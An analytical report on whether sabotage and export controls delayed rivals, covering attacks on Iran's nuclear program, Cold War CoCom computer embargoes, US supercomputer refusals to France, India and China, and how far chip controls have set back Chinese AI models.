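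Michael Eisenstadt, an American military analyst, puts more weight on the attacks. His *Attacking Iran’s Nuclear Program* (2025) lists the killing, the Natanz sabotage and the Karaj attack, each followed by an Iranian escalation, and concludes that covert action had reached diminishing returns by 2021 and may have become counterproductive. The dates weaken his case for the first two attacks. He argues that Iran could respond without much fear because Israel was unwilling to back up its covert attacks with military force.

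Faster enrichment probably would not have let Iran get a bomb any sooner if weaponisation still needed about a year, as US agencies thought, because it would not have shortened that step. Jewish Insider (2021) reported that the threat assessment of April 2021 found Iran was not doing the weapons work a bomb would require.

The IAEA's report of May 2025 showed that Iran's stock of 60 percent uranium had grown by about 134 kilograms in a little over three months, about 11 times the rate Iran had planned in April 2021. The stock began as a small political gesture but became the main reason that the bombing of June 2025 delayed Iran's program so little. Iran's choices after 2021 and the failure of the talks contributed more to the size of the stock than the sabotage did.

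### The cost of concealment

Iran hid its work at Natanz before any known attack on it, and the site stayed secret until an opposition group revealed it in August 2002. Concealment is therefore not always a response to pressure, because states also hide weapons programs to avoid it.

Fordow is a better example of threats driving a program underground. American, British and French leaders revealed the plant in September 2009, days after Iran had told the IAEA it was building one. Iran told inspectors that it had chosen the site in 2007 as a backup in case of a military attack on Natanz. Satellite images showed construction there as early as 2002, so this explanation may have been partly an excuse. Even so, Iran had good reason to fear an attack by then, and it started the plant well before Stuxnet.

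Iran built each new site deeper than the last. Eisenstadt puts the main hall at Natanz about 8 metres underground, Fordow at 75 to 90 metres, and the newer halls near Natanz at more than 90. In July 2020 an explosion wrecked the building where Iran assembled centrifuges at Natanz, and in September Iran said it would build the replacement inside a mountain. The 2020 law required the atomic energy agency to follow the standards of the Passive Defense Organisation, which is responsible for protecting sites from attack, when choosing where to put its new centrifuges. After the Karaj attack, Iran moved centrifuge production to underground sites at Isfahan and Natanz. These moves are easier to attribute to the attacks than the enrichment levels are, because a program that wasn't being attacked would have little reason to build tunnels.

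Stephen Herzog, who edited a book on failed nuclear policies, argues in the Belfer Center's *Why Do Nuclear Policies Backfire?* that strikes and sabotage that look like victories can "teach proliferators to go deeper underground". Burying a plant can protect it even after its secrecy fails. Western intelligence found Iran's Fordow plant before it opened, but the rock protected it for another 16 years, until the United States used its heaviest bombs.

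Once inspectors can see less of a program, every later estimate of it gets worse. After the Karaj attack, Iran refused to repair the IAEA's damaged cameras, and the agency could no longer be sure how many centrifuges Iran was making. Eisenstadt thinks a small secret plant might need only a few hundred advanced machines, so once that many could be missing, analysts have to allow for a hidden plant in every breakout estimate. The loss of access since June 2025 has created the same uncertainty about the uranium. Braut-Hegghammer warned that attacks can give outsiders a false sense of security.

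Hiding a program also slows it down. Iraq's obsession with secrecy ruled out some better methods, and tunnels take years to dig. Eisenstadt estimates that Iran could resume enriching on a useful scale one to two years after a strike if it hurried, but that rebuilding slowly enough to escape detection would take much longer. A government that fears another attack may therefore delay its own program, though outsiders can't easily measure the delay.

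## What did earlier bans on computer exports achieve?

From 1949 to 1994, the United States worked through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), an informal group of Western governments and Japan that agreed to restrict sales of computers and other technology to the Soviet bloc. Soviet electronics lagged behind America's throughout, and officials often gave the controls some of the credit. But the evidence that the controls caused much of the lag is weak, partly because the Soviet economy made poor use even of the Western technology it obtained.

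### What CoCom controlled

*Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025) uses CoCom's history to question the current American controls on China. CoCom had no treaty, because some members did not want to publicize that they were discriminating against Soviet trade. Its members, 17 by 1989, met in Paris to negotiate lists of banned technologies, which included computers and software, telecommunications systems and metalworking machinery. A member could ask the others to allow a sale if the item no longer mattered militarily or was unlikely to reach the armed forces. In the 1970s, when relations with Moscow were warmer, there were thousands of these exceptions a year.

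American officials gradually worried less about finished machines and more about the knowledge needed to make them. In 1976 a Pentagon task force led by J. Fred Bucy of Texas Instruments argued that even ordinary commercial computers should be controlled, because their widespread use would prepare Soviet society to exploit advanced technology. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, Washington pressed its partners to restrict exports of personal computers too.

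The rules loosened as the Cold War ended. In August 1990 the Commerce Department let the American firm Control Data sell six mainframes to the Soviet Union for studying reactor safety. The company said they were the most powerful computers ever sent there from the West, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. OKs Mainframe Sale to Soviets* (1990).

### How far behind was the Soviet Union?

Maurice Mountain, who directed the Pentagon's export control work, estimated in 1978 that controls on Soviet electronics had contributed to an American lead of about two to five years. In the CIA's *Technology for Peace* (1984), director William Casey put the Soviet lag in microelectronics at about five years, down from ten in the mid-1970s. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985) gave similar figures. But a 1986 CIA report, described in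 The Foreign Service Journal (2025), estimated that the Soviet semiconductor industry was eight to nine years behind.

| Estimate | Soviet lag in the mid-1970s | Soviet lag at the time of the estimate | What it said about controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain, 1978 | not given | 2 to 5 years | they contributed to the lead |
| CIA director, 1984 | 10 years | about 5 years | much Western equipment was getting through |
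| U.S. Department of Defense, 1985 | 10 to 12 years | 4 to 6 years | acquired equipment had narrowed the gap |
| CIA report, 1986 | not given | 8 to 9 years | "possibly" a factor in the gap |

All four figures measure the whole lag, so they don't show how much of it the controls caused. They also differ by several years, which may be more than the effect of the controls. Mountain's 1978 estimate of two to five years is hard to reconcile with the ten or more that later officials gave for the mid-1970s, and the 1985 and 1986 estimates differ by about four years. Some of the difference may come from comparing different things, since a country can lag less in military applications than in mass production. The officials also had reasons to prefer certain answers. Mountain was judging his own program, while Casey and the Pentagon wanted stricter enforcement, and a shrinking lead supported their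 case.

The Pentagon's figures allow a rough estimate of how much time the leaks saved the Soviet Union. If it would have stayed 10 to 12 years behind without the equipment it acquired, the equipment saved it about six years, and an embargo without leaks might have added that much delay. To estimate the delay that the actual embargo caused, we would need to know how far behind Soviet industry would have been if it could have bought freely.

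Other assessments gave no figure. Philip Hanson, a British economist who studied Soviet use of Western technology, concluded in 1981 that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military power because it helped to delay progress. In April 1982 the CIA reported that weak enforcement had let the Soviets catch up faster than expected in using integrated circuits in weapons. This suggests that tighter controls would have done more, but it doesn't show what the existing ones did. In private the agency usually doubted the controls, and James Noren, a CIA economist, wrote in 2001 that it had consistently rated them poorly because Washington often failed to get other countries to join in and the Soviets usually found substitutes inside their own bloc.

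### How equipment got through

According to the U.S. Department of Defense, Soviet weapons designers sent requests for Western technology to the Military Industrial Commission, which coordinated weapons development. The commission passed approved requests to the intelligence services and the trade ministry. In the late 1970s it set aside about half a billion rubles a year to fill these requests, or roughly $1.4 billion in American purchasing power. One request was for a Fairchild machine that tested memory chips. The Soviets obtained it and copied the design, which saved them several hundred person-years of work.

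A second program bought or smuggled more than 2,500 pieces of Western chipmaking equipment for production lines between the early 1970s and the early 1980s. Casey wrote that Western technology had equipped Zelenograd, the Soviet counterpart to Silicon Valley, "literally from scratch".

The scale of this effort is evidence that the controls caused some trouble, because governments don't normally smuggle what they can buy openly. Collectors also filled only about a third of the requests each year. But the requests included classified weapons designs, which no Western government would have sold even without CoCom, so the unfilled two-thirds only loosely measure the embargo's effect. In late 1983 and early 1984, West German and Swedish customs officials also seized several advanced VAX computers and 30 tons of related equipment bound for the Soviet Union.

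In the most notorious leak, Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned one, broke CoCom's rules by selling the Soviets computer-controlled milling machines. American intelligence discovered in 1987 that a Leningrad shipyard had used them to make quieter submarine propellers. Lind and Mastanduno write that Toshiba had refused earlier Soviet approaches but reconsidered when it learned that French firms were already selling similar equipment.

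The Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, says that nine machines costing about $17 million cut the range at which American forces could detect Soviet submarines from a hundred miles to about five. It gives no source and probably overstates the machines' effect. The Soviet navy had been making its submarines quieter since the 1970s, and an American spy ring led by John Walker had told Moscow how easily the US Navy could track the older ones. The machines may have given the Soviets quieter submarines some years sooner, but the navy would have kept making progress without them.

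### Why the gap stayed open

If so much equipment got through, something else must explain the lag, and most analysts blame the Soviet economy. Factory managers had to meet production quotas. Installing new technology interrupted production, and managers gained little if it succeeded. The Pentagon wanted stricter controls, but it too blamed weak incentives, rigid bureaucracy and excessive secrecy for Soviet dependence on the West.

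Some Soviet workplaces struggled to use the Western equipment they imported. Xerox sold 4,000 photocopiers to the Soviet Union. The Foreign Service Journal cites a 1975 survey that found many of them idle years later, while 85 percent of Soviet design offices still copied drawings by hand. At one chemical plant, managers made the British exporters rewrite an instruction to open a valve so that it said to use both hands and gave the number of turns.

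Copying also kept the Soviets behind. Their Ryad computers reproduced IBM's designs, first the 360 series and then the 370. Copying spared Soviet engineers some mistakes, but they could not start until IBM had finished, and IBM had moved on by the time a copy was in production. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry whom Lind and Mastanduno cite, argues that this strategy condemned the Soviets to backwardness. If he is right, technology that got through the embargo caused some of the lag, because it discouraged Soviet engineers from designing their own computers.

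### Growing lists and angry allies

Besides discussing CoCom's leaks, Lind and Mastanduno argue that controls that start narrow tend to spread, which makes them harder to enforce. A government can rarely separate a rival's military technology from its civilian technology, so officials keep finding new items to ban. Crises add to the pressure to ban more. After Soviet troops drove into Afghanistan in trucks from a plant with Western equipment, American politicians wanted to restrict ordinary industrial machinery. Officials in Washington also didn't want to be blamed for letting something dangerous through. In the 1980s the Pentagon was still insisting on controls over personal computers that anyone could buy in a shop.

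Longer lists of controlled goods caused quarrels with allies, whose companies lost the sales. The worst quarrel came after Poland declared martial law in December 1981. The United States extended its sanctions to European firms supplying a Soviet gas pipeline with equipment based on American technology. European governments told their companies to ignore the order and fulfil their contracts, and the sanctions hardly affected the Soviet Union. American firms lost business too, because customers who feared American rules looked for parts made elsewhere.

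Lind and Mastanduno expect these problems to be worse with China. The Soviet Union directly threatened most of CoCom's members, and the whole Warsaw Pact accounted for at most a tenth of their trade. China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and it can retaliate by withholding critical minerals. The United States now negotiates with governments one at a time, so restrictions start on different dates and Chinese firms can stockpile in between. Above all, Chinese companies compete in world markets and have repeatedly absorbed and improved on foreign technology, as they did with solar panels and batteries. Lind and Mastanduno therefore suspect the controls that began in 2022 may strengthen Chinese technology in the long run.

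Their point about absorption can also support the opposite conclusion. If Soviet factories wasted much of what they obtained, refusing to sell to them achieved little. A country whose engineers can use every machine they buy loses more when a supplier refuses to sell. Those engineers are also better at making a substitute, as China's were after Soviet advisers left in 1960, so the effect of a refusal depends on how hard the item is to make. Lind and Mastanduno accept that the United States and its closest partners dominate advanced chip technology. The more complete that dominance is for a particular machine, the longer a buyer should need to replace it.

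An embargo can be useful even if it leaks. A single smuggled sample may be enough to copy a design, but an industry needs thousands of working machines, with spare parts and maintenance. Leese (2023) gives CoCom more credit than Lind and Mastanduno do, arguing that the computer embargo disadvantaged the Soviet Union, which bought and stole computer technology instead of creating it. That may be true, but the embargo and the failings of central planning lasted for the same decades, so their effects are very hard to separate.

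### Three bans on supercomputers

Refusals to sell individual machines are easier to study, because the dates are known and the buyer's own computers can be compared with what it was refused. The United States refused supercomputers or their parts to France in the 1960s, India in the 1980s and China in 2015. Each time, it was mainly worried about nuclear weapons, which designers simulate on fast computers.

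| Country | What the United States refused | Domestic machine | Already under way? | Compared with the best available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | Control Data and IBM's largest computers, 1965 | Iris 80, about 1970 | no, although France had computer makers | mid-range, far slower than the machine refused |
| India | a Cray X-MP/24, 1987 | PARAM 8000, 1991 | only in small research projects | about a twentieth of the top speed |
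| China | Intel processors, 2015 | Sunway TaihuLight, 2016 | yes, for years | fastest in the world |

France wanted a nuclear force outside NATO's control, and from April 1964 American policy was to refuse equipment that would directly help such a force. That year Control Data and IBM announced new computers much faster than anything France could make. The French Atomic Energy Commission was interested, but Washington refused an export licence in May 1965, according to Mounier-Kuhn's *Les supercalculateurs* (2013). The two governments compromised in October 1966. The commission's civilian side got its Control Data 6600 a year later, but the ban remained for its weapons division. Civilian scientists therefore waited about two and a half years after the refusal, though they would have spent some of that time waiting for delivery anyway.

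The French government launched the Plan Calcul, a program to build a national computer industry, in 1966, partly because of the refusal to export the 6600 and partly because the American company General Electric had taken control of Bull, France's leading computer maker, in 1964. The plan never produced a rival to the 6600. It aimed first at mid-range business machines, and its proposed large computer, the P4, stayed vague. The plan's Iris 80 was roughly equal to the IBM 360/60, announced in 1964. *Plan Calcul* (2022), a study of the program's archives, concludes that the government wanted a normal industry but ended up as its funder, manager and customer. France still had 148 large computers of all makes by 1969, more than any country except the United States.

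The ban on computer exports to France's weapons division probably didn't delay the country's hydrogen bomb. France tested one in August 1968, eight and a half years after its first atomic bomb, while China took less than three years. *The Real Story Behind the Making of the French Hydrogen Bomb* (Billaud and Journé 2008) attributes the slow progress to officials who would not fund the work and designers who did not know how to make the fuel burn. The designers already had powerful American computers, including an IBM Stretch, which had been the fastest in the world a few years earlier.

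In June 1965, a month after the licence refusal, the head of the fusion group asked for all the laboratory's computing power to write a new simulation program. Pierre Billaud, who ran the laboratory, thought the missing piece was an idea, and removed him. Billaud co-wrote the account, so he has an interest in showing that he was right. But the solution did come as a new concept, helped by a tip from a foreign source. It came in 1967, while the ban was still in force, so a lack of computing power was not what had delayed the program.

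By the 1970s the ban had become hard to defend even in Washington. The French weapons division wanted a Control Data 7600, and according to a U.S. State Department memo, the French ordered one after hearing that the United States would view the request favorably. In May 1976, *Memorandum From Secretary of State Kissinger to President Ford* recommended approving the sale. Kissinger expected that a refusal would lead the French to combine several weaker American computers they already owned and would not stop their weapons work, "though it may slow that process somewhat".

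India asked for a Cray X-MP/24 in the mid-1980s to forecast the monsoon. The United States refused, and in 1987 offered a smaller Cray with conditions meant to keep it away from weapons work. India had it running by about 1989. In direct response to the refusal, the Indian government founded the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing in 1988 to build an Indian supercomputer within three years. Indian laboratories had already built small parallel computers, which split a problem among many processors.

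Its PARAM 8000 appeared in 1991. The full version could in theory do about a billion calculations a second, roughly twice as many as the Cray that India had first requested. But programmers found it hard to get close to that speed with so many weak processors, and the fastest Japanese computer of the day could do about 22 billion. India still depended on imports, because the PARAM used British-designed chips that the American ban did not cover.

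Gary Milhollin, an American campaigner against the spread of nuclear weapons, said that India's having to build its own computer, the PARAM, vindicated the ban. He was quoted in a press report published after a later Cray sale to India had collapsed, and reproduced in *delayed delivery obsoleted sn1205 before delivery* (2021). He was right if the aim was to leave India with a worse machine several years later, but that doesn't show that the ban delayed any weapon. India had exploded a nuclear device in 1974 without a supercomputer, and American scientists had designed the first atomic bombs with desk calculators and punched-card machines, so the ban could have hindered only more advanced designs.

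The dates don't support the view that the US ban on computer exports to China backfired, though it looks like the clearest example of a ban that did. In February 2015 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to four Chinese supercomputing institutions, which it suspected of helping with nuclear weapons research. Intel could no longer supply the processors for an upgrade to Tianhe-2, then the fastest computer in the world. Sixteen months later China unveiled Sunway TaihuLight, which used only Chinese processors and ran at 93 petaflops, or 93 million billion calculations a second, on the standard ranking test. Tianhe-2 ran at 34 petaflops and the fastest American machine at 18.

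Sixteen months is too short to design a new processor, make about 41,000 of them and build a computer around them. An earlier Chinese supercomputer, Sunway BlueLight, had used the same family of processors in 2011. The ban may have raised the priority of Chinese chips in later projects, but TaihuLight would have been built without it. TaihuLight was also weaker than its ranking suggested. On a test that depends more on fetching data from memory, which many scientific programs do constantly, it ran at 0.37 petaflops, compared with 0.58 for Tianhe-2.

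The ban delayed the upgrade of the computer it was aimed at, Tianhe-2, by two to three years. The computer's owner, the National University of Defense Technology, had planned to finish the upgrade in 2015. It replaced the Intel parts with its own accelerator, and the improved machine entered the world rankings in June 2018, at 61 petaflops. China had a faster computer in the meantime.

The effect on Chinese weapons work was probably smaller still. Lind and Mastanduno report that the university got Intel chips despite the ban, and Gregory Allen of CSIS called the restrictions "completely ineffective" at stopping sales through shell companies. China's main nuclear weapons laboratory, the Academy of Engineering Physics, had been under American restrictions since 1997, but in 2023 *The Wall Street Journal* found from the academy's own research papers that it was using advanced Intel and Nvidia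 chips, including types sold openly on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site.

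## How far have chip export controls set back Chinese AI?

In 2015 the United States refused processors to four Chinese supercomputing institutions, but at least one of them got American chips anyway. In October 2022 it banned sales of the most advanced AI chips to anyone in China. The ban has severely cut China's supply of these chips but has affected Chinese AI models much less. The best Chinese models trail the best American ones by roughly three to eight months, depending on who measures the gap and how, and the controls probably explain only part of it.

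AI companies use thousands of chips together for weeks or months to train a model, then use other chips to run it for users. Compute, the processing capacity of these chips, limits how large a model a company can train and how many people can use it.

### Four years of controls

| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The United States bans sales to China of AI chips at least as capable as Nvidia's A100, released in 2020 |
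| October 2023 | It extends the ban to the A800 and H800, which Nvidia had slowed down in order to keep selling in China |
| December 2024 | It restricts the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need |
| April 2025 | It requires licences for the H20, a much weaker chip that Nvidia made for China, then relents that summer |
| December 2025 | President Trump announces that Nvidia may sell China the H200 |
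| January 2026 | A new rule lets officials approve H200 sales case by case |
| Nvidia's third quarter, to late October 2026 | Nvidia sells China $2.4 billion of licensed chips |
| November 2026 | Nvidia stops shipping them |

The United States and its allies also restrict sales of the machines that make advanced chips and bar TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, from making AI chips for Chinese companies.

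The H200 was a large concession on paper. According to McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, it has over six times the processing power of the H20 and nine times the normal limit for sales to China. But China seems to have bought few of them. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) puts quarterly sales to China of Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, at $2.4 billion. At $25,000 to $30,000 each, that would be 80,000 to 100,000 chips. Those sales were about 2 percent of Nvidia's revenue for the quarter, which Xinhua reported as $115.8 billion, compared with the 20 to 25 percent that China supplied before the controls.

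Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told analysts about the halt on November 17, 2026, the day after the United States tightened its rules again.

### Huawei's chips against Nvidia's

McGuire compares the output of Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, with Nvidia's by multiplying each chip's processing power by the number made. Estimates of Huawei's production vary widely, so McGuire uses two cases. The median case is based on the higher public estimates, and the high case assumes twice as many chips.

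| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei chips, median case | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
| Huawei chips, high case | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million |
| Nvidia chips | 4.5 million | 6.75 million | 10.1 million |
| Huawei's share of Nvidia's computing power, high case | 5% | 4% | 2% |

In the median case, Huawei's share starts at under 3 percent and falls to 1 percent by 2027. It falls in both cases, even though Huawei's production at least doubles each year, because Nvidia's chips are improving much faster. The best American chip was about five times as powerful as Huawei's best in late 2025, and the two companies' published plans imply that it will be 17 times as powerful by the second half of 2027.

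McGuire wrote the article in December 2025 to argue against the H200 decision, and the figures for 2026 and 2027 are forecasts. Still, most of the assumptions favour Huawei. The US Commerce Department expected China to make only 200,000 AI chips in 2025, half the median case. The comparison also uses rated processing power, and researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek found that Huawei's Ascend 910C performs only 60 percent as well as Nvidia's H100. Leaving out China's smaller chip designers makes China look weaker than it is, though probably not by enough to change the conclusion.

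The controls on equipment seem to have held Huawei back a great deal. SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips in China, is stuck at the 7-nanometre manufacturing process, which Nvidia last used for an AI chip in 2020. Huawei did not plan to release a chip better than Nvidia's H200 until the end of 2027, more than three years after the H200 went on sale.

Memory may be the tighter limit. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, estimated that Huawei could produce up to 1.5 million dies (the pieces of silicon that do a chip's calculations) in 2025, enough for about 750,000 of its 910C chips, which use two each. But SemiAnalysis expected Huawei to finish only 200,000 to 300,000 because the company lacked high-bandwidth memory, which the United States had restricted in 2024. Memory was therefore on the critical path, and more dies alone would not have produced more chips.

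None of this directly measures the delay to Chinese AI. Without the controls, Chinese companies would mostly have bought Nvidia's chips, as they did before 2022, and Huawei might have made fewer chips of its own. The controls delay Chinese AI only to the extent that they reduce the total compute available to Chinese developers, including imports, old stock and chips rented abroad.

### Converting a compute gap into time

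A shortage of compute translates into a lag because the leaders' compute grows so quickly. Suppose the compute in a leading training run grows by a factor of g every year, and a rival has 1/r as much as the leader. The rival is then where the leader was L years ago, when the leader's compute was smaller by the same factor r. Since compute grows by g to the power L in L years, that power must equal r, which gives:

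lag ≈ ln r / ln g

In a hypothetical case where g is 4 and the rival has a fifth of the leader's compute, the lag is ln 5 / ln 4, or about 1.2 years. Each extra year of lag requires a gap four times larger, so a rival with a twenty-fifth of the leader's compute is only twice as far behind, at 2.3 years.

Only the part of the gap that the controls caused counts as delay. If the leader has ten times as much compute as the rival, and compute grows fourfold a year, the rival is ln(10) / ln 4, or about 1.7 years, behind. If the leader would have had three times as much without controls, the controls caused ln(10/3) / ln 4, or about 0.9 years, of that lag.

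McGuire reports that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown an average of 4.2-fold a year since 2018. Nvidia's output seems to be growing at a similar rate. The article equates 3 million H200s with about 9 percent of Nvidia's computing power for 2026, and 4.5 million with about 3 percent for 2027, which implies roughly 4.5-fold growth in a year. The research group Epoch AI estimates the compute used to train individual models, but it labels the three estimates used here speculative.

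| Gap | Ratio (r) | Lag if g is 4.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of OpenAI's GPT-5 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, 2025 | 4.4 | 1.0 years |
| Data centre spending by American and Chinese cloud companies, about 2025 | 7 | 1.4 years |
| Chips made by Nvidia and Huawei, 2026, high case | 25 | 2.2 years |
| Training compute of xAI's Grok 4 and Qwen3-Max, 2025 | 33 | 2.4 years |
| Chips made by Nvidia and Huawei, 2027, median case | 100 | 3.2 years |

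The results range from one to three years, mainly because the ratios measure different things. The two rows on chips overstate the lag of Chinese developers because those developers don't depend on Huawei alone. The row on spending assumes a dollar buys the same amount of compute in both countries.

The hardest part of estimating the delay is knowing how large the compute gap would have been without controls. Nvidia's earlier sales offer a rough guide. If China had kept buying 20 to 25 percent of Nvidia's output, the rest of the world would have had three to four times as much new compute as China. With controls and no imports, China's only new chips in 2026 would be Huawei's, equal to 4 percent of Nvidia's output in the high case, and the rest of the world would have 25 times as much new compute. This implies a delay of about 1.3 to 1.5 years, which is probably an overestimate because it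 counts only one year's new chips and ignores those that Chinese companies already owned, rented or smuggled in.

In McGuire's scenario for 2026, Nvidia sells China 3 million H200s, worth 9 percent of its output. By the same method, these sales and Huawei's chips together would have brought the ratio down to about 7 and the delay to about half a year. McGuire describes the sales as a boost of at least two to three years because that figure counts the time until China's own factories could have made as much compute. Both answers can be right, but only the formula measures the delay in reaching the frontier, meaning the level of the best models, because it compares China with leaders who keep advancing.

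Actual sales were far smaller. Even a year of sales to China at the rate of Nvidia's third quarter would have been about 1 percent of Nvidia's yearly output.

### How far behind the models are

Researchers can also compare AI models directly by giving them the same benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks. The lag is the number of months since a leading model first reached the trailing model's current score.

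Epoch AI compares the best American and Chinese models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. In a separate analysis, it compares the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with the best closed ones. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), runs its own tests, some of them never published. In July 2026 it published *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2*, on a model from a Beijing company. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) uses an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, to find the first publicly available closed model that matched each open-weight model.

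| Measurement | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to December 2025 | best Chinese and best American models | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier | about 8 months |
| Epoch AI, from January 2026 | best open-weight and best closed models, from any country | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.2, the American model it resembled overall | about 6 months between release dates |
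| Raschka, December 3, 2026 | Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and the best closed models | 93 days |

The two comparisons of open-weight with closed models only approximate a comparison of China with the United States. The leading open-weight model in December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was Chinese, and the leading American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Both comparisons leave out any Chinese model that its developer kept closed, so China's best model could be closer to the frontier than they suggest.

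Another reason for the spread is that some benchmarks overstate the models' abilities. DeepSeek's published results put V4 Pro level with American models released about two months earlier, while CAISI's put it level with GPT-5, released about eight months earlier. CAISI chose its benchmarks in advance and included some that developers could not have seen. On public mathematics competitions, V4 Pro scored between 96 and 97 percent, about the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On PortBench, an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another language, it scored 44 percent to GPT-5.5's 78 percent.

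*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found the same pattern, with open models 8 to 10 months behind on private tests and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not, so Raschka's three-month estimate may be too short if the index relies heavily on public tests.

CAISI combines its results with a method from school examinations that gives each model an ability score and each task a difficulty score. The more a model's ability exceeds a task's difficulty, the more likely the model is to solve it. By this measure, GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times those of DeepSeek V4 Pro. At the current pace, a lag of eight months can mean a large difference in what the models can do.

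The cyber results for GLM-5.2 show this more clearly. CAISI found its hacking skills similar to those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. But the frontier had advanced a lot in those four months. On a test of building attacks on flawed software, GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent, while Mythos Preview, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, scored 57 percent. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) likewise found Moonshot's July model well below the newest American ones.

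A gap in scores, like a gap in compute, can be converted into time with a growth rate. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. In November 2025 Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored about 145 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro about 154, a gap of seven or eight months at that rate. Epoch's average gap of 8 points between open and closed models in early 2026 equals seven months at the same rate, but the lag by release dates was four months, possibly because the best score was rising faster than its trend. Each score also has a margin of error of a few points, and one point equals nearly a month, so nobody can measure these lags to the nearest few weeks.

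These figures set a rough upper limit on the delay. Unless Chinese developers would have been ahead of American ones without the controls, the controls have delayed China's best released models by at most the whole lag, which is about eight months by the longest recent measurement. Raschka notes that labs may reach a score privately before they publish a model, so the true lag is longer if American companies hold back their best models for longer than Chinese ones do.

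### Why the models are closer than the chips

The formula gave a delay of 1.3 to 1.5 years, but the models suggest eight months at most. Several factors the formula leaves out help explain the difference.

Developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about five times as much compute to train GPT-4, released in March 2023, as Moonshot used for Kimi K2 Thinking in 2025. Yet Kimi scored about 19 points higher. Better methods spread through published papers and staff who change jobs, so a rival with fewer chips still gets much of the benefit.

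The formula can also account for better methods. If they triple the value of a given amount of compute every year, and both sides get them at once, useful compute grows by a factor of 4.2 × 3, or 12.6, a year. The rival then reaches any given level sooner, and the delay shrinks from 1.3–1.5 years to about 9 or 10 months. The tripling is illustrative, and the lag is longer if Chinese developers learn of new methods late. But this change alone brings the formula's estimate close to the longest measured lag.

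Chinese developers can also copy American models by sending them millions of questions and training their own models on the answers, a technique known as distillation. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) says that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, but the committee wants penalties for the practice, and outsiders can't easily check how much it contributes. Distillation mostly helps a follower catch up with the model it copies, so it shortens a lag more easily than it removes one. Because distillation may have shortened the lag, a short lag doesn't prove that Chinese companies could keep up on their own.

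The 2022 rules still allowed Nvidia to sell H800s to China until October 2023, and DeepSeek used those chips to train V3, the base of its reasoning model R1. Companies use chips for years after buying them, so the lags measured in 2024 and 2025 partly reflect a period when the controls had barely begun to limit China's supply. The effect should grow as those chips age and leading AI companies' training runs get larger, unless Chinese companies find other sources of chips.

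American cloud companies were spending about seven times as much on AI data centres as Chinese ones in late 2025, and Goldman Sachs expected the ratio to reach nine by 2027. McGuire says this is because Chinese companies cannot get chips to fill the buildings. That probably explains most of the gap, but American companies are also richer and would have outspent Chinese ones to some extent even without the controls. However, McGuire thinks China equals or beats the United States in talent, research, data and electricity. If so, compute is the main thing holding China back, and the controls are responsible for more of whatever lag remains.

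National chip totals are also a poor guide to what a single laboratory can do. To produce a competitive model, China needs only one company with enough chips for a large training run. If chips are scarce, it can concentrate them in that company, leaving fewer for everyone else.

Allowing for all of this, export controls seem most likely to have delayed China's best public models by a few months, and a delay of two years or more is very unlikely. The controls may well have had a larger effect on how widely Chinese companies can use their models, because copying and better methods do less to replace the chips needed to serve millions of users or run many AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves). DeepSeek has said repeatedly that access to compute is its biggest constraint. But no published measurement tracks the capacity to run models as benchmarks track their quality, so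 the length of the delay in wider use is unknown.

### Is the gap widening or closing?

People who expect the gap to widen usually base their argument on chips. McGuire's figures show Huawei's computing power falling as a percentage of Nvidia's every year to 2027, which means a longer lag. The drop from 4 percent in 2026 to 2 percent in 2027 would add about half a year. Recent reporting also suggests a widening gap. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expects its usual six months between major releases to stretch to 12 or more if it loses all access to computing overseas. AFP's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) cites experts who say the latest restrictions are reducing access to chips in the short term.

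CAISI wrote in May that the American frontier tended to lead China's by roughly eight months, and Epoch AI found an average lag of seven months since 2023. Both estimates are evidence for a steady gap, but an average can hide a trend, and Epoch's lags ranged from four to 14 months.

The evidence that the gap is closing comes from more recent models and public tests. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Stanford University's AI Index put the difference between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent. In September, ABC News reported in the headline of *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) that China was closing the gap. In October, Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Artificial Analysis scored the new model above all its rivals except Claude Opus 5.5, the first time an open-weight model had come so close to the top. On the index that Raschka uses,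 DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind when its weights came out in January 2025, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in the summer of 2026, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in November.

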